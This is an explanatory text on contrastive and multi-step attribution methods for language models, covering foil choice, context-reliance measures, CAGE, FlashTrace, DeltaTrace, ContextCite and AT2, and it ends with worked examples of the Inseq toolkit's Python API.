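Subtracting the alternative token's log-probability from the target token's cancels the softmax's sum over the vocabulary and removes effects common to both tokens. The difference also keeps a useful gradient when the model is nearly certain.

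*Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021) had already explained why a text classifier chose one label over another. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, applied the idea to language models, where each step has tens of thousands of possible tokens. In their example, GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Ordinary Input × Gradient tends to give the highest score to the last word, "from", which explains the "-ing" ending but not the choice of verb. In the contrastive explanations, "dog" supports "barking" over the foil "crying", and "stop" supports it over the foil "walking".

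Yin and Neubig adapted three methods. With $e_i$ for the embedding of input token $i$, $q$ for the model's output for a token, such as its logit, and $x_{\neg i}$ for the input with token $i$ zeroed out, they are:

- **Contrastive gradient norm:** $\lVert \nabla_{e_i} (q_y - q_f) \rVert_1$
- **Contrastive Input × Gradient:** $\nabla_{e_i} (q_y - q_f) \cdot e_i$
- **Contrastive erasure:** $\big(q_y(x) - q_y(x_{\neg i})\big) - \big(q_f(x) - q_f(x_{\neg i})\big)$

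For the last two, subtracting the outputs first gives the same result as computing a score for each token and subtracting the scores. For the norm, the order matters. If the gradients for the two tokens are $(3, 0)$ and $(0, 3)$, each has an L1 norm of 3, so subtracting the norms gives 0, while the L1 norm of the difference is 6.

Because a norm has no sign, it can't show whether "dog" favours "barking" or "sleeping". Inseq users who want the direction have to replace its default norm with another way of combining the entries.

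Yin and Neubig give the logit as their example of a model output. Inseq offers the difference in probabilities and, according to Inseq's *Step Functions*, an equivalent function for logits. Probability and logit differences can give different scores. In the example above, removing "is" leaves the logit difference between "barking" and "sleeping" at 2 but lowers the probability difference from 0.76 to 0.68, because "of" takes probability from both verbs. The probability difference therefore gives "is" a score of 0.08, even though "is" did not affect the choice between the two verbs.

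### Tests on grammar and on people

Yin and Neubig first tested whether contrastive scores point to the word that decides a grammatical choice. They used BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs that differ in one respect, where only one sentence in each pair is grammatical. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for example, the foil is "herself" and the deciding word is "teenagers". They wrote rules to find the deciding word in 12 kinds of sentence pair and checked how high each method ranked it.

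The table gives the mean reciprocal rank, which averages scores of 1 for first place, 0.5 for second, 0.33 for third and so on. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-Neo 2.7 billion.

| Method | GPT-2 | GPT-2, with foil | GPT-Neo | GPT-Neo, with foil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.58 | – | 0.59 | – |
| Gradient norm | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Input × Gradient | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
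| Erasure | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

The foil helped every method slightly. Random scores do well here because the sentences are so short that the right token often ranks near the top by chance.

Individual results also differed widely from the averages. When a pronoun had to agree in gender with an earlier name, a foil raised the result for Input × Gradient on GPT-2 from 0.47 to 0.79. For pairs such as "this mouse" and "this mice", where the deciding word comes immediately before the prediction, it lowered the result from 0.98 to 0.51. The method probably did so well there without a foil because it favours the preceding word. On GPT-2, the benefit of a foil grew with the distance to the deciding word for all three methods, but on GPT-Neo the benefit for erasure shrank with distance.

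This test measures plausibility, because it assumes that the model used the word that determines which token is grammatical. When GPT-2 preferred the ungrammatical token, using a foil gave no consistent advantage. The model may not have relied on that word in these cases, so the result isn't necessarily a failure of the method.

In the second test, ten graduate students in machine learning guessed which of two words GPT-2 had considered more likely. They gave 4,000 answers on 20 pairs of easily confused words. Yin and Neubig chose sentences so that the model was right half the time, which kept the students from succeeding by always picking the correct word.

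| Explanation shown | Correct guesses | Explanations rated useful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | – |
| Input × Gradient | 64.0% | 62.1% |
| Input × Gradient, with foil | 65.6% | 63.9% |
| Erasure | 63.1% | 46.5% |
| Erasure, with foil | 64.6% | 64.9% |

A foil improved the students' guesses by about 1.5 percentage points, a borderline significant effect (p = 0.050), while their opinion of erasure improved by 18 points. When the model had chosen the wrong word, they guessed correctly 47 to 52% of the time, which is about chance, whichever explanation they saw.

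### Newer models and longer prompts

In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to mistakes on four current benchmarks, covering instruction-following, mathematics, coding and software tool use. The tool-use prompts averaged about 12,000 tokens. The researchers used AttnLRP to explain the logit of the first wrong token minus that of a correct alternative, so positive scores mark input tokens that pushed the model towards its mistake.

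In one case, the user asked for a Japanese travel itinerary in the style of Shakespeare, without commas. The Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters wrote "In the land of thy golden halls" followed by a comma. The foil was "and". The word "commas" in the instruction should have had a clearly negative score, which it did in the version with 4 billion parameters but not in this one.

Input scores alone explained most of the failures on three of the benchmarks. Many mathematical mistakes remained unexplained even after Tan and colleagues traced the scores through the layers. For example, after working out that $1.0175^{20}$ is about 1.4, the small model continued with a 0 instead of a 1. No word in the prompt explains this, because the mistake lies in the calculation.

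To compare methods, Tan and colleagues masked the highest-scoring tokens in 60 failures until the model's first choice was no longer the wrong token. This took an average of 1.7 tokens with AttnLRP, 2.0 with CP-LRP and 3.7 with plain gradients. All three methods were given a foil, so the comparison doesn't show how much the foil contributed. Moving the model away from its mistake is also easier than making it write the right token.

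Tan and colleagues also ran larger Qwen3 models on the cases where the small model failed to follow instructions. The larger models usually preferred the correct token, and the scores of the instruction words moved from roughly neutral to clearly negative. They consider this evidence that larger models improve for the right reasons. But some of the shift is automatic, because the scores divide up a logit difference that has moved towards the correct token.

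This study is a more realistic test than BLiMP, but its models had at most 8 billion parameters, so it provides little evidence about the largest models.

### Who chooses the foil?

The choice of foil changes what is being explained. If the foil is "sleeping", the choice of "barking" depends only on "dog". If the foil is "of", the word "is" matters more, because the question is then why the model wrote a verb at all. A foil that the model would never have written therefore tends to produce an explanation of basic grammar.

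Sometimes the hypothesis being tested determines the alternative. Inseq's *Custom Attribution Targets for Contrastive Attribution* contrasts the Italian articles *il* and *la* in a translation of "I said hi to the manager" to find out why the model assumed the manager was a man. The word "manager" has the most influence.

Finding a foil takes more work for mistakes in longer outputs. Tan and colleagues had four language models propose the first wrong token and had people check the proposals. They then looked through the ten most likely tokens at that point for one that would lead back to a correct answer. If there was none, they checked a stronger model's top ten, and if that also failed, they used their own judgement. They also required the wrong token's logit to be more than 1 above the foil's, so that small rounding errors could not account for the preference.

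Only 17 to 41% of the failures on each benchmark passed all these checks. Tan and colleagues excluded about two thirds of the failures on the instruction-following and tool-use tasks because they could not identify a suitable foil. The explained failures are therefore a selected group, in which changing one token is enough to correct the answer.

Similar foils seem to give similar explanations. In 12 cases, Tan and colleagues tried three other pairs of tokens, and on average 7.5 of the ten highest-scoring input tokens stayed the same. Yin and Neubig had earlier computed 800 million contrastive explanations for GPT-2 and grouped foils whose explanations relied on the same input words. When the actual word was "he", one group contained "she", "her" and "herself". When it was "man", one group contained words for inanimate things, such as "fruit", "ship" and "glass". One foil from each group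 may therefore be enough.

### Foils of different lengths

A single logit difference compares two tokens, but the alternative may be a phrase. Inseq lets users supply a whole alternative text and compares the two texts step by step. Version 0.4.0 required both texts to have the same number of tokens. Since version 0.5.0 their lengths can differ, and Inseq aligns them from the right by default.

Aligning two texts from the right works well when one is the other with extra context in front, because their endings match. It works less well for two different continuations. If each word is one token, aligning "The dog is barking" with "The dog is fast asleep" from the right usefully pairs "barking" with "asleep", but it also pairs "is" with "fast" and "dog" with "is". Users can specify the pairs themselves or have Inseq match words with a multilingual language model. The automatic option suits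 texts with the same meaning, such as two translations of one sentence.

Even when "barking" is aligned with "asleep", their logits come from different prefixes, because "barking" follows "is" and "asleep" follows "fast". The difference between the logits therefore reflects the change in prefix as well as the choice of word. The cleanest comparison is at the first token where the texts diverge, here "barking" against "fast", although "fast" alone may not represent "fast asleep" very well.

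### Comparing two inputs

We can also keep the output fixed and change the input. In translation, "they" may become *elles* or *ils* in French, depending on whom an earlier sentence mentioned. To see whether that sentence mattered, run the model with and without it, using the same prefix, and compare the probabilities. Let $P_C$ be the probabilities with the context and $P_0$ those without it. Common measures are:

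- **Probability difference:** $P_C(y) - P_0(y)$
- **Likelihood ratio:** $P_C(y) / \big(P_C(y) + P_0(y)\big)$
- **Pointwise cross-mutual information (P-CXMI):** $\log \big(P_C(y) / P_0(y)\big)$
- **KL divergence:** $\sum_v P_C(v) \log \big(P_C(v) / P_0(v)\big)$

Suppose the context raises the probability of *elles* from 0.10 to 0.80, lowers that of *ils* from 0.85 to 0.15, and leaves the other tokens at a combined 0.05. For *elles*, the four measures are 0.70, 0.89, 2.08 and 1.40. If the context instead raised a rare word from 0.001 to 0.008, the probability difference would be only 0.007, but the likelihood ratio and P-CXMI would be the same as for *elles*. Those two measures always rank tokens in the same order because both increase with the ratio of the two probabilities and depend on nothing else.

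*When Does Translation Require Context?* (2021) introduced P-CXMI to find words whose translation depends on earlier sentences. P-CXMI is positive when the context makes the word more likely. *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation* (Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues, 2023) prints the formula with the fraction upside down, which reverses the sign.

KL divergence is the only one of the four that covers the whole vocabulary, so it can detect a change even when the generated token's probability stays the same. Sarti and colleagues tested how well such measures find the words in French translations that people had marked as depending on context. KL divergence did at least as well as P-CXMI and the likelihood ratio. The share of gradient attribution that fell on the context did poorly, so a large total score for the context does not show that the context changed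 the word.

These measures show whether the context mattered, but not which of its words did. To find out, we can use one of them as a target function, and here the choice has an unexpected consequence. $P_0$ comes from a run without the context, so it is a constant as far as the context's tokens are concerned. For those tokens, the gradient of $P_C(y) - P_0(y)$ is the same as the gradient of $P_C(y)$ alone, and the comparison has added nothing. The gradient of the KL divergence does depend on $P_0$:

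$$\nabla D_{\text{KL}} = \sum_v \log \frac{P_C(v)}{P_0(v)}\; \nabla P_C(v)$$

In the example, *elles* gets a weight of 2.08, *ils* a weight of −1.73 and every other token 0. The result is close to a contrast between *elles* and *ils*, but nobody has to choose a foil. Alternatively, the model's most probable token without the context can serve as an explicit foil, as in Sarti and colleagues' method, PECoRe.

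The same comparison works for a single input token. In *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, Pramanik and colleagues (2026) mask tokens and use KL divergence to measure the information lost, which is one of three parts of their score. Because KL divergence is never negative, this part can't distinguish a token that made the generated word more likely from one that made it less likely.

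## How are scores for single tokens turned into an explanation of a whole passage?

The attribution matrix for a 200-token answer has 200 columns, but people usually want to know why the model gave the answer as a whole. The log-probability offers a simple way to combine the columns, because the logarithm turns the product of the step probabilities into a sum:

$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

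We can use this sum as the target function. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so Input × Gradient gives the same scores as adding up the 200 columns, with one backward pass instead of 200. The same is true of Integrated Gradients if every step uses the same baseline. It isn't true of norms, because the result depends on whether we add before or after taking the norm, as it did with foils.

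Suppose a user writes "Be polite. What is the capital of France?" and the model answers "Paris, sir". The middle columns of the table show how much the log-probability of each answer word falls when we remove one prompt word. Averaging these columns ranks the prompt words in the same order as adding them, unless we first rescale each column to add up to 1.

| Prompt word | "Paris" | "sir" | Sum | Mean after rescaling |
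|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 3.6 | 0 | 3.6 | 0.45 |
| polite | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.55 |

The sum gives "France" by far the highest score. Rescaling ranks "polite" first because it gives "sir" as much weight as "Paris", although "sir" depended much less on the prompt. The sum better shows what made this answer likely.

Totals also favour tokens that appear early in the output, since they are inputs to more steps. In the translation matrix from the beginning, *Die* has four scores that add up to 0.26. *kalte* has only one score, 0.22, so its total is lower even though that score is higher than any of the four for *Die*.

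### From word pieces to sentences

Merging the rows of the matrix requires a similar choice. If the three tokens of *Trägheit* score 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, their sum is 0.30, their mean is 0.10 and their maximum is 0.15. A one-token word with a score of 0.20 ranks below *Trägheit* by the sum but above it by the mean or the maximum.

The differences are larger for sentences. Sentence A has twenty tokens that score 0.02 each. Sentence B has one token that scores 0.30 and three that score 0.01 each.

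| | Sum | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence A | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Sentence B | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.30 |

Sums favour long sentences, and means can bury one decisive word in a long sentence. There is no standard choice here either, so two papers can rank sentences differently even if their token scores agree. (Inseq packages such merging steps as aggregator classes.)

Adding token scores is easiest to justify when they are shares of a measured quantity. In *DeltaTrace*, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026) run the model on the original prompt and again with the chosen prompt tokens replaced by an end-of-text token, keeping the response the same. They then divide the difference in the response's log-probability among the replaced tokens.

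Like DeepLIFT, DeltaTrace works with differences between two runs, but it also has a rule for products. If $P$ is the matrix of attention weights and $V$ holds the value vectors, then

$$\Delta(PV) = \bar P\, \Delta V + \Delta P\, \bar V$$

where the bars denote averages over the two runs. Suppose an attention weight rises from 0.2 to 0.4 and the value from 1 to 5. The product rises by 1.8, of which the value gets $0.3 \times 4 = 1.2$ and the weight gets $0.2 \times 3 = 0.6$. The softmax rule also uses both runs, so a saturated attention weight still gets credit if it was different in the masked run. A sentence's total is then its share of the measured change, and it can be negative.

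### When the answer follows from the model's own text

Suppose the prompt is "How many eggs are in a dozen? Answer in French", and the model writes "twelve" as a reasoning step before answering "douze". When we explain "douze", "twelve" gets a score of 0.9 and "French" gets 0.1. When we explain "twelve", "dozen" gets a score of 1.

"Dozen" therefore has a direct score of 0 for the answer. If we remove the model's own text from the ranking and rescale, "French" gets 1 and "dozen" still gets 0. That is correct if the question is what would happen if we deleted "dozen" but left "twelve" in place. It is misleading if we want to know where the answer came from, because without "dozen" the model would probably not have written "twelve" at all. Multiplying along the path gives the indirect influence:

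$$\text{dozen} \rightarrow \text{twelve} \rightarrow \text{douze}: \quad 1.0 \times 0.9 = 0.9$$

"Dozen" now scores 0.9 and "French" 0.1.

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, measured this effect on a task that requires finding several facts in a long text. They used AttnLRP to explain the answers of Qwen3 8B. The reasoning tokens received about 80% of the total score, and more than 90% when the reasoning was longer. Reasoning also made the ranking of the prompt tokens worse. When only prompt tokens were ranked, the share of key tokens that appeared in the top tenth fell from 26% to below 10%.

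Explaining the reasoning and the answer together partly solves the problem. In the example, "dozen" gets 1.0 from "twelve" and "French" gets 0.1 from "douze", so the two words are ranked correctly. But if the model had also written "eggs" in its reasoning and never used it, the word "eggs" in the prompt could score as high as "dozen".

### Adding up influence along paths

In December 2025, *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* introduced CAGE, which does this multiplication for every path. Its authors, Walker and Ewetz, build a graph in three steps:

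1. Use any attribution method to score all earlier tokens, including the model's own, for each generated token.
2. Set negative scores to zero and rescale the rest, so that the scores for each generated token add up to 1.
3. Multiply the scores along each path from a prompt token to the output, and add up the paths.

Let $A_{ij}$ be the share of generated token $i$ that comes from earlier token $j$, so that each generated token has a row instead of a column. Then $A$ contains the paths with one step, $A^2$ those with two steps, and so on:

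$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

The series ends because every step leads to an earlier token. For each generated token, the scores in $Y$ for the prompt tokens add up to 1. To explain a passage, we add the rows for its tokens.

This resembles attention rollout, with generated tokens in place of layers, and has a similar weakness. Suppose "twelve" depended half on "dozen" for the number and half on "How many" for the kind of word to write. CAGE would pass 0.45 to each, even if the answer used only the number. Because of the rescaling, even a comma that hardly depended on anything passes on a full share.

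Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on two Llama 3 and two Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They compared it with adding up the direct scores of the prompt sentences, using five base methods. There were three tasks:

- **Facts:** list three of nine claims from Wikipedia.
- **Math:** solve word problems padded with the sentence "Unrelated sentence."
- **MorehopQA:** answer questions that require several steps of reasoning.

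For the maths problems, the measure was how many of the relevant sentences received between half and one and a half times an equal share of the score. CAGE improved this measure in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40% on average. The gains came mostly from the perturbation methods. On Qwen 3 8B, the simplest of these rose from 0.230 to 0.425, while Integrated Gradients stayed at 0.58. The choice of base method therefore mattered more than the graph in this case.

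Another test was to delete prompt sentences from the highest score to the lowest and measure how fast the probability of the original output fell. CAGE did better in all 120 comparisons, although some differences were only 0.001.

In one example from the Facts task, CAGE was used to explain the second and third claims the model listed. It also gave a high score to the prompt sentence behind the first claim. The paper interprets this as the model keeping track of what it had already used. That is plausible, but CAGE would raise that sentence's score if the later claims depended on the first one for any reason, such as its format.

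In Walker and Ewetz's deletion test, where lower scores are better, dropping the rescaling worsened the score for perturbation on Qwen 3 8B from 0.186 to 0.212. It slightly improved the score for attention multiplied by Integrated Gradients, from 0.351 to 0.346, although they report that dropping the rescaling made the results consistently worse.

### Explaining thousands of reasoning tokens

CAGE needs scores for every generated token. Pan and colleagues report that Integrated Gradients can take over 10 hours for one 5,000-token output. Their method, FlashTrace, explains a whole span at once. Its scores are similar to ALTI's, but it first adds up the vectors of all the tokens in the span. An attention head copies the same vector from a position to every token that attends to it, scaled by the attention weight. If three answer tokens give a position weights of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, FlashTrace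 computes the copied vector once and multiplies it by 0.6, the sum of the weights.

FlashTrace repeats the procedure to trace the answer back through the reasoning to the input. The first pass explains the answer. The second explains the reasoning tokens, weighted by their scores from the first, and further passes can follow. In the dozen example, the first pass gives "twelve" a score of 0.9, and the second assigns that 0.9 to "dozen". Each pass takes about as much computation as one forward pass, and Pan and colleagues report a speedup of more than 130 times over existing methods. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) also combines direct and indirect contributions, for models that take images as well as text.

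Like ALTI, FlashTrace doesn't show whether a token made the output more or less likely. Contributions to different tokens in the span can also cancel out when FlashTrace adds the vectors.

Liang and colleagues used Qwen3-8B to compare DeltaTrace with FlashTrace and five other methods on 1,243 examples. On tasks that required following a chain of variable assignments, DeltaTrace found 88% of the relevant tokens and FlashTrace found 77%. On HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents, DeltaTrace found all the supporting sentences in 85% of cases and FlashTrace in 75%, but AttnLRP did better than both, with 88%.

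DeltaTrace also had the best result on 10 of 13 deletion tests. It had an advantage because the tests replaced tokens with the same end-of-text token that DeltaTrace uses and measured the log-probability that it divides up. FlashTrace still did better on the three tasks that asked for the values of several keys, and DeltaTrace did better on the three that asked for several values of one key.

### Tracing an answer through a conversation

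The same problem arises when a model answers after many turns of dialogue. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) describes an airline assistant that tells a customer "your travel insurance will provide a full refund". A single round of attribution gives the highest score to a message confirming the cancellation, which doesn't mention insurance. The claim came from the customer's health reason and an insurance entry in the booking record, which the assistant had combined in an earlier turn.

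Tokengeist finds the three most relevant earlier turns, then explains each of those in the same way. It stops at messages from the user or the system. When it reaches the result of a tool, such as a database lookup, it goes to the turn in which the assistant called the tool. A turn's score is the highest score of any sentence in it, so a long turn doesn't score higher just because it is long.

On TauBench, a set of conversations with airline and shop assistants, the share of original sources found rose from 18% to 87% on average for two attention-based methods. The rule for tool results accounts for almost none of this gain. GPT-4.1 wrote the conversations, but the attention weights came from smaller open models, so the results show that Tokengeist can find where information came from, but not that GPT-4.1 used it in that way. Tang and colleagues found similar improvements when the same model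 wrote the text and was used to explain it. The correct answers also came from language models, and people checked only a sample of them.

### Scoring sentences directly

Perturbation can skip token scores altogether and remove whole sentences. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, do this with far fewer runs than there are sentences:

1. Split the context into sentences.
2. Remove a random half of them on average, and compute the probability of the original response.
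3. Repeat this, for instance 32 times.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the response's probability from which sentences were present.

The fitted model is called a surrogate. With $v_i = 1$ if sentence $i$ is present and 0 if not, and $p(v)$ for the probability of the response, it has the form

$$\log \frac{p(v)}{1 - p(v)} \approx b + \sum_i w_i v_i$$

The weight $w_i$ is the attribution score of sentence $i$. The left side is the log-odds, which can take any value, while a probability must be between 0 and 1.

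One ContextCite example has 98 sentences and only 32 runs, so many different sets of weights would fit the data. ContextCite uses LASSO, a form of regression that penalises large weights and sets most weights to exactly zero. This works because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences.

Random removal also helps when two sentences contain the same fact, a case in which leave-one-out gives both a score of 0. ContextCite removes both in about a quarter of its runs. If the log-odds are 1 when at least one of the sentences is present and 0 otherwise, an ordinary linear fit gives each a weight of 0.5, as Integrated Gradients did for the film review. (The LASSO penalty would lower these weights somewhat.)

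Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on summaries and two question-answering datasets. With 32 runs, it did at least as well as attention, gradient norms, text similarity and leave-one-out. One test measured how well the scores predicted the effect of random removals, which is what ContextCite learns to do. In a more independent test, they hid malicious instructions in the context, and ContextCite gave these the highest score more than 95% of the time.

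Other methods reduce the computation that leave-one-out itself requires. For example, *AttriBoT* (2024) uses a smaller model in place of the original, but the smaller that model is, the less faithful the scores are to the original model.

ContextCite has to fit a new surrogate for each statement. AT2, the attention method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues published in 2025, fits one for all future statements. A sentence's score is

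$$\sum_{l,h} \theta_{lh}\, a_{lh}$$

where $a_{lh}$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $l$ gives to the sentence, added over the sentence's tokens and averaged over the output tokens. The coefficient $\theta_{lh}$ says how far to trust that head. AT2 learns these coefficients from 32 random ablations of each of 2,000 examples. Coefficients learned from general instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself.

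Both methods leave the earlier part of the response unchanged when they explain a later statement. If the model has already written "twelve", removing the sentence with "dozen" may barely change the probability of "douze". AT2 can score reasoning sentences as well as the context, but tracing those sentences back to the prompt would require repeated attribution, as in Tokengeist.

### Models that return only text

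Users can't see the probabilities that many commercial models compute. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues proposed a method for this case, called ESCI, in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (August 2026). They collect prompts and responses from the model and train a separate network to give each pair a number, called the energy, which should be low for real pairs and high for mismatched ones.

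A second network then learns to select prompt sentences. Training rewards the network when the selected sentences have low energy with the output sentence being explained and the remaining sentences have high energy. A penalty keeps the selection small.

To test it, they had the language model write one biography from the selected facts alone and another from the remaining facts. They measured how well each text supported the original sentence and took the difference, where higher is better. The two measurements are versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

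| How the facts were selected | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.244 | −0.283 |
| Matching words | 0.060 | 0.180 |
| Asking the model itself | 0.066 | 0.289 |
| ESCI | 0.108 | 0.228 |
| LIME, using text only | 0.131 | 0.250 |

ESCI does better than word matching here, but word matching did much better than ESCI with two other ways of comparing the texts. On Gemma, simply asking the model also worked better than ESCI. The more basic problem is that ESCI learns which sentences tend to go with which responses, and a prompt sentence can fit the response well without having influenced it. Rezaee and colleagues describe their method as observational rather than causal.

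### The cost of a long explanation

The table compares the cost of explaining one passage of $M$ generated tokens.

| Method | Access needed | One-off cost | Cost per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAGE with Integrated Gradients, 20 steps | gradients | none | $20M$ forward and backward passes |
| FlashTrace | internal vectors | none | about one forward pass per hop |
| DeltaTrace | internal vectors | none | two forward passes and one backward pass |
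| ContextCite | response probabilities | none | 32 or more forward passes |
| AT2 | attention weights | about 64,000 forward passes | less than half a forward pass |
| ESCI | text only | 20,000 queries | no queries |

For 5,000 generated tokens, CAGE with Integrated Gradients would need 100,000 backward passes. Building the graph by perturbation takes much less compute, since one run with a sentence removed can show the effect on every later token. A prompt and response with 400 sentences would need about 400 runs.

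Training AT2 takes about as much computation as 2,000 ContextCite explanations with 32 runs each, so it is worthwhile only for frequent use. Rezaee and colleagues calculate that ESCI matches LIME in total queries after 20 prompts, because their version of LIME uses 1,000 queries per prompt. ESCI would need 625 prompts to match a method that uses only 32 queries per prompt, though ContextCite can't run without probabilities.

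DeltaTrace and FlashTrace now use similar amounts of time and memory. On 16 examples with Qwen3-8B, Liang and colleagues measured totals of 11.4 seconds for DeltaTrace and 12.2 seconds for FlashTrace with a single hop, or less than a second per example. Peak memory was 18.8 gigabytes for DeltaTrace and 21.5 gigabytes for FlashTrace.

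## What does the Inseq toolkit do, and how is it used?

Inseq (2021) connects two Python libraries. Transformers, from Hugging Face, loads and runs most publicly available language models, and Captum supplies attribution methods for neural networks in general. Most of Captum's methods explain one output number at a time, so Inseq repeats them for each generated token and returns the attribution matrix.

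Inseq's creators are Gabriele Sarti, Nils Feldhus, Ludwig Sickert, Oskar van der Wal, Malvina Nissim and Arianna Bisazza, who worked at the universities of Groningen and Amsterdam and the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence. In their 2023 paper, they explain that interpretability research had mostly covered classifiers, partly because few tools existed for generated text. According to the front page of Inseq's documentation, a small team of graduate students led by Sarti maintains the toolkit.

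### From a sentence to a heatmap

This code translates a sentence into French and explains the translation with Integrated Gradients:

```python
import inseq

translator = inseq.load_model("Helsinki-NLP/opus-mt-en-fr", "integrated_gradients")
result = translator.attribute(
    "Hello world, here's the Inseq library!",
    attribute_target=True,
    n_steps=100,
    step_scores=["probability"],
)
result.show()
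```

`load_model` takes the name of a model on Hugging Face's website and the name of an attribution method. After the sentence to translate, `attribute` has three more arguments here:

- `attribute_target=True` scores the prefix as well as the source text.
- `n_steps=100` sets the number of points on the path from the baseline to the input.
- `step_scores=["probability"]` adds a row with the probability of each generated token.

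The model first writes the complete translation. Inseq then explains the translated tokens one at a time, starting from the first, by giving the model the source and the translated tokens before the current one. In Inseq's introductory guide, the example sentence has 13 source tokens and its translation has 12. Each pair of source and translated tokens gets 512 scores, one for each entry of the embedding, so there are 79,872 scores for the source alone. `show` reduces these to one score per pair and draws a coloured grid in a notebook or terminal.

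The full set of numbers stays in `result`, so users can try another way of combining them without running the model again. They can also save the numbers to a file, along with the model name, method name and settings.

Because generation and attribution are separate, users can supply their own output as a second argument, and Inseq will skip generation and explain that text token by token. This shows which parts of the input would support a translation that the model didn't choose. Sarti and colleagues caution that this has limits when the supplied text is very different from what the model would write. The probability row helps identify such cases. If a supplied token has a probability of 0.0001, the scores for later tokens describe the model's behaviour on a prefix it would almost never produce.

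For a long output, `attr_pos_start` and `attr_pos_end` limit attribution to a range of tokens, which saves computation when the user only needs to explain one pronoun.

### A contrastive call

The next example, adapted from the README that Sarti and colleagues maintain, asks why GPT-2 would continue a sentence with "he" and not "she":

```python
model = inseq.load_model("gpt2", "input_x_gradient")
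prompt = "The manager went home because"
result = model.attribute(
    prompt,
    prompt + " he was sick",
    attributed_fn="contrast_prob_diff",
    contrast_targets=prompt + " she was sick",
    step_scores=["contrast_prob_diff"],
)
result.show()
```

- The first text is the prompt.
- The second is the text to explain. It repeats the prompt because GPT-2 is a decoder-only model.
- `attributed_fn` sets the target function. `contrast_prob_diff` is the difference between two probabilities. Without this argument, Inseq explains the probability of the generated token.
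- `contrast_targets` is the text that supplies the foils.
- `step_scores` prints the value of the difference at each step.

Only the column for "he" is useful for answering the question. In the next column, both texts contain "was", and only the prefixes differ. Suppose the difference is 0.30 for "he" and 0.002 for "was". Inseq rescales each column to add up to 1, so the two columns look equally informative in the heatmap. Only the printed step scores show that there was almost no difference to explain for "was".

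### The attribution methods

*Democratizing Advanced Attribution Analyses of Generative Language Models with the Inseq Toolkit* (Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues, 2024) lists twelve attribution methods for Inseq version 0.6.0. Some of them can also score the vectors at an intermediate layer.

| Family | Can score intermediate layers | Input only |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based | Saliency, Input × Gradient, DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients | GradientSHAP, Discretized Integrated Gradients, Sequential Integrated Gradients |
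| Internals-based | Attention weights | – |
| Perturbation-based | Value zeroing | Occlusion, LIME, ReAGent |

The list leaves out AttnLRP and most corrections to attention, including rollout, vector norms and ALTI. Users of that version who want a gradient-free alternative to raw attention weights can use value zeroing or another perturbation method.

For generated text, LIME randomly masks parts of the input and fits a linear model to the resulting probabilities of one generated token. The fit usually gives more weight to masked inputs that are closer to the original. According to Inseq's release notes, its version of LIME adapts code written for classifiers.

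Suppose GPT-2 has continued "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking", and we mask only "stop" and "dog". The probability of "barking" is 0.8 with both words, 0.7 without "stop", 0.2 without "dog" and 0.1 without either. This formula fits all four results, with $v = 1$ for a word that is present and 0 for one that is masked:

$$P(\text{barking}) = 0.1 + 0.1\,v_{\text{stop}} + 0.6\,v_{\text{dog}}$$

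The scores are therefore 0.1 for "stop" and 0.6 for "dog". ContextCite fits one such model for a whole response, but Inseq's LIME fits a new one for each generated token. With 100 variations per token, a 200-token answer takes 20,000 runs.

ReAGent, which Zhao and Shan published in 2024, is meant to avoid the unnatural gaps that occlusion leaves in a sentence. A second language model fills each gap with a plausible word, so "Super Mario Land is a game that developed by" might become "Super Mario Land is a film that produced by". The scores start out random, and the method improves them in rounds. With the settings in the release notes for Inseq's *v0.6.0*, a round works like this:

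1. Replace a random 30% of the input tokens.
2. Measure how far the probability of the generated token falls.
3. Raise the scores of the replaced tokens by an amount that depends on the fall, and lower the others.
4. Keep only the five highest-scoring tokens and replace the rest. If the generated token is still among the model's three most likely choices, stop.

The example runs eight of these searches in parallel, each limited to 3,000 rounds, so explaining one generated token can require up to 24,000 altered inputs, not counting the checks in step 4. Two runs can also give different scores because the replacements are random.

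Plausible replacements also cause a problem, because they can carry the same information as the original. If "Zelda" replaces "Mario", the next word is still likely to be "Nintendo", so "Mario" gets a low score even if the model relied on it.

### Other target functions

Inseq uses the term "step function" for any quantity it can compute at each generation step. Users can print a step function next to the heatmap or use it as the target of a gradient or perturbation method. Besides those already described, such as the KL divergence, Inseq has several that measure uncertainty:

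- `entropy` measures how evenly the model spreads its probability. It is 0.69 when two tokens have a probability of 0.5 each, and 0.06 when they have 0.99 and 0.01.
- `top_p_size` counts how many of the most likely tokens it takes to exceed a chosen total probability.
- `mc_dropout_prob_avg` runs the model several times with random parts switched off and averages the probability of the generated token.

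Attributing the entropy shows which input tokens affected the model's uncertainty, regardless of which token it then generated. The default heatmap can't show whether an input token raised or lowered the uncertainty, because gradient scores are norms, which are never negative. `top_p_size` is a whole number, so it has no useful gradient and is only suitable for printing or perturbation.

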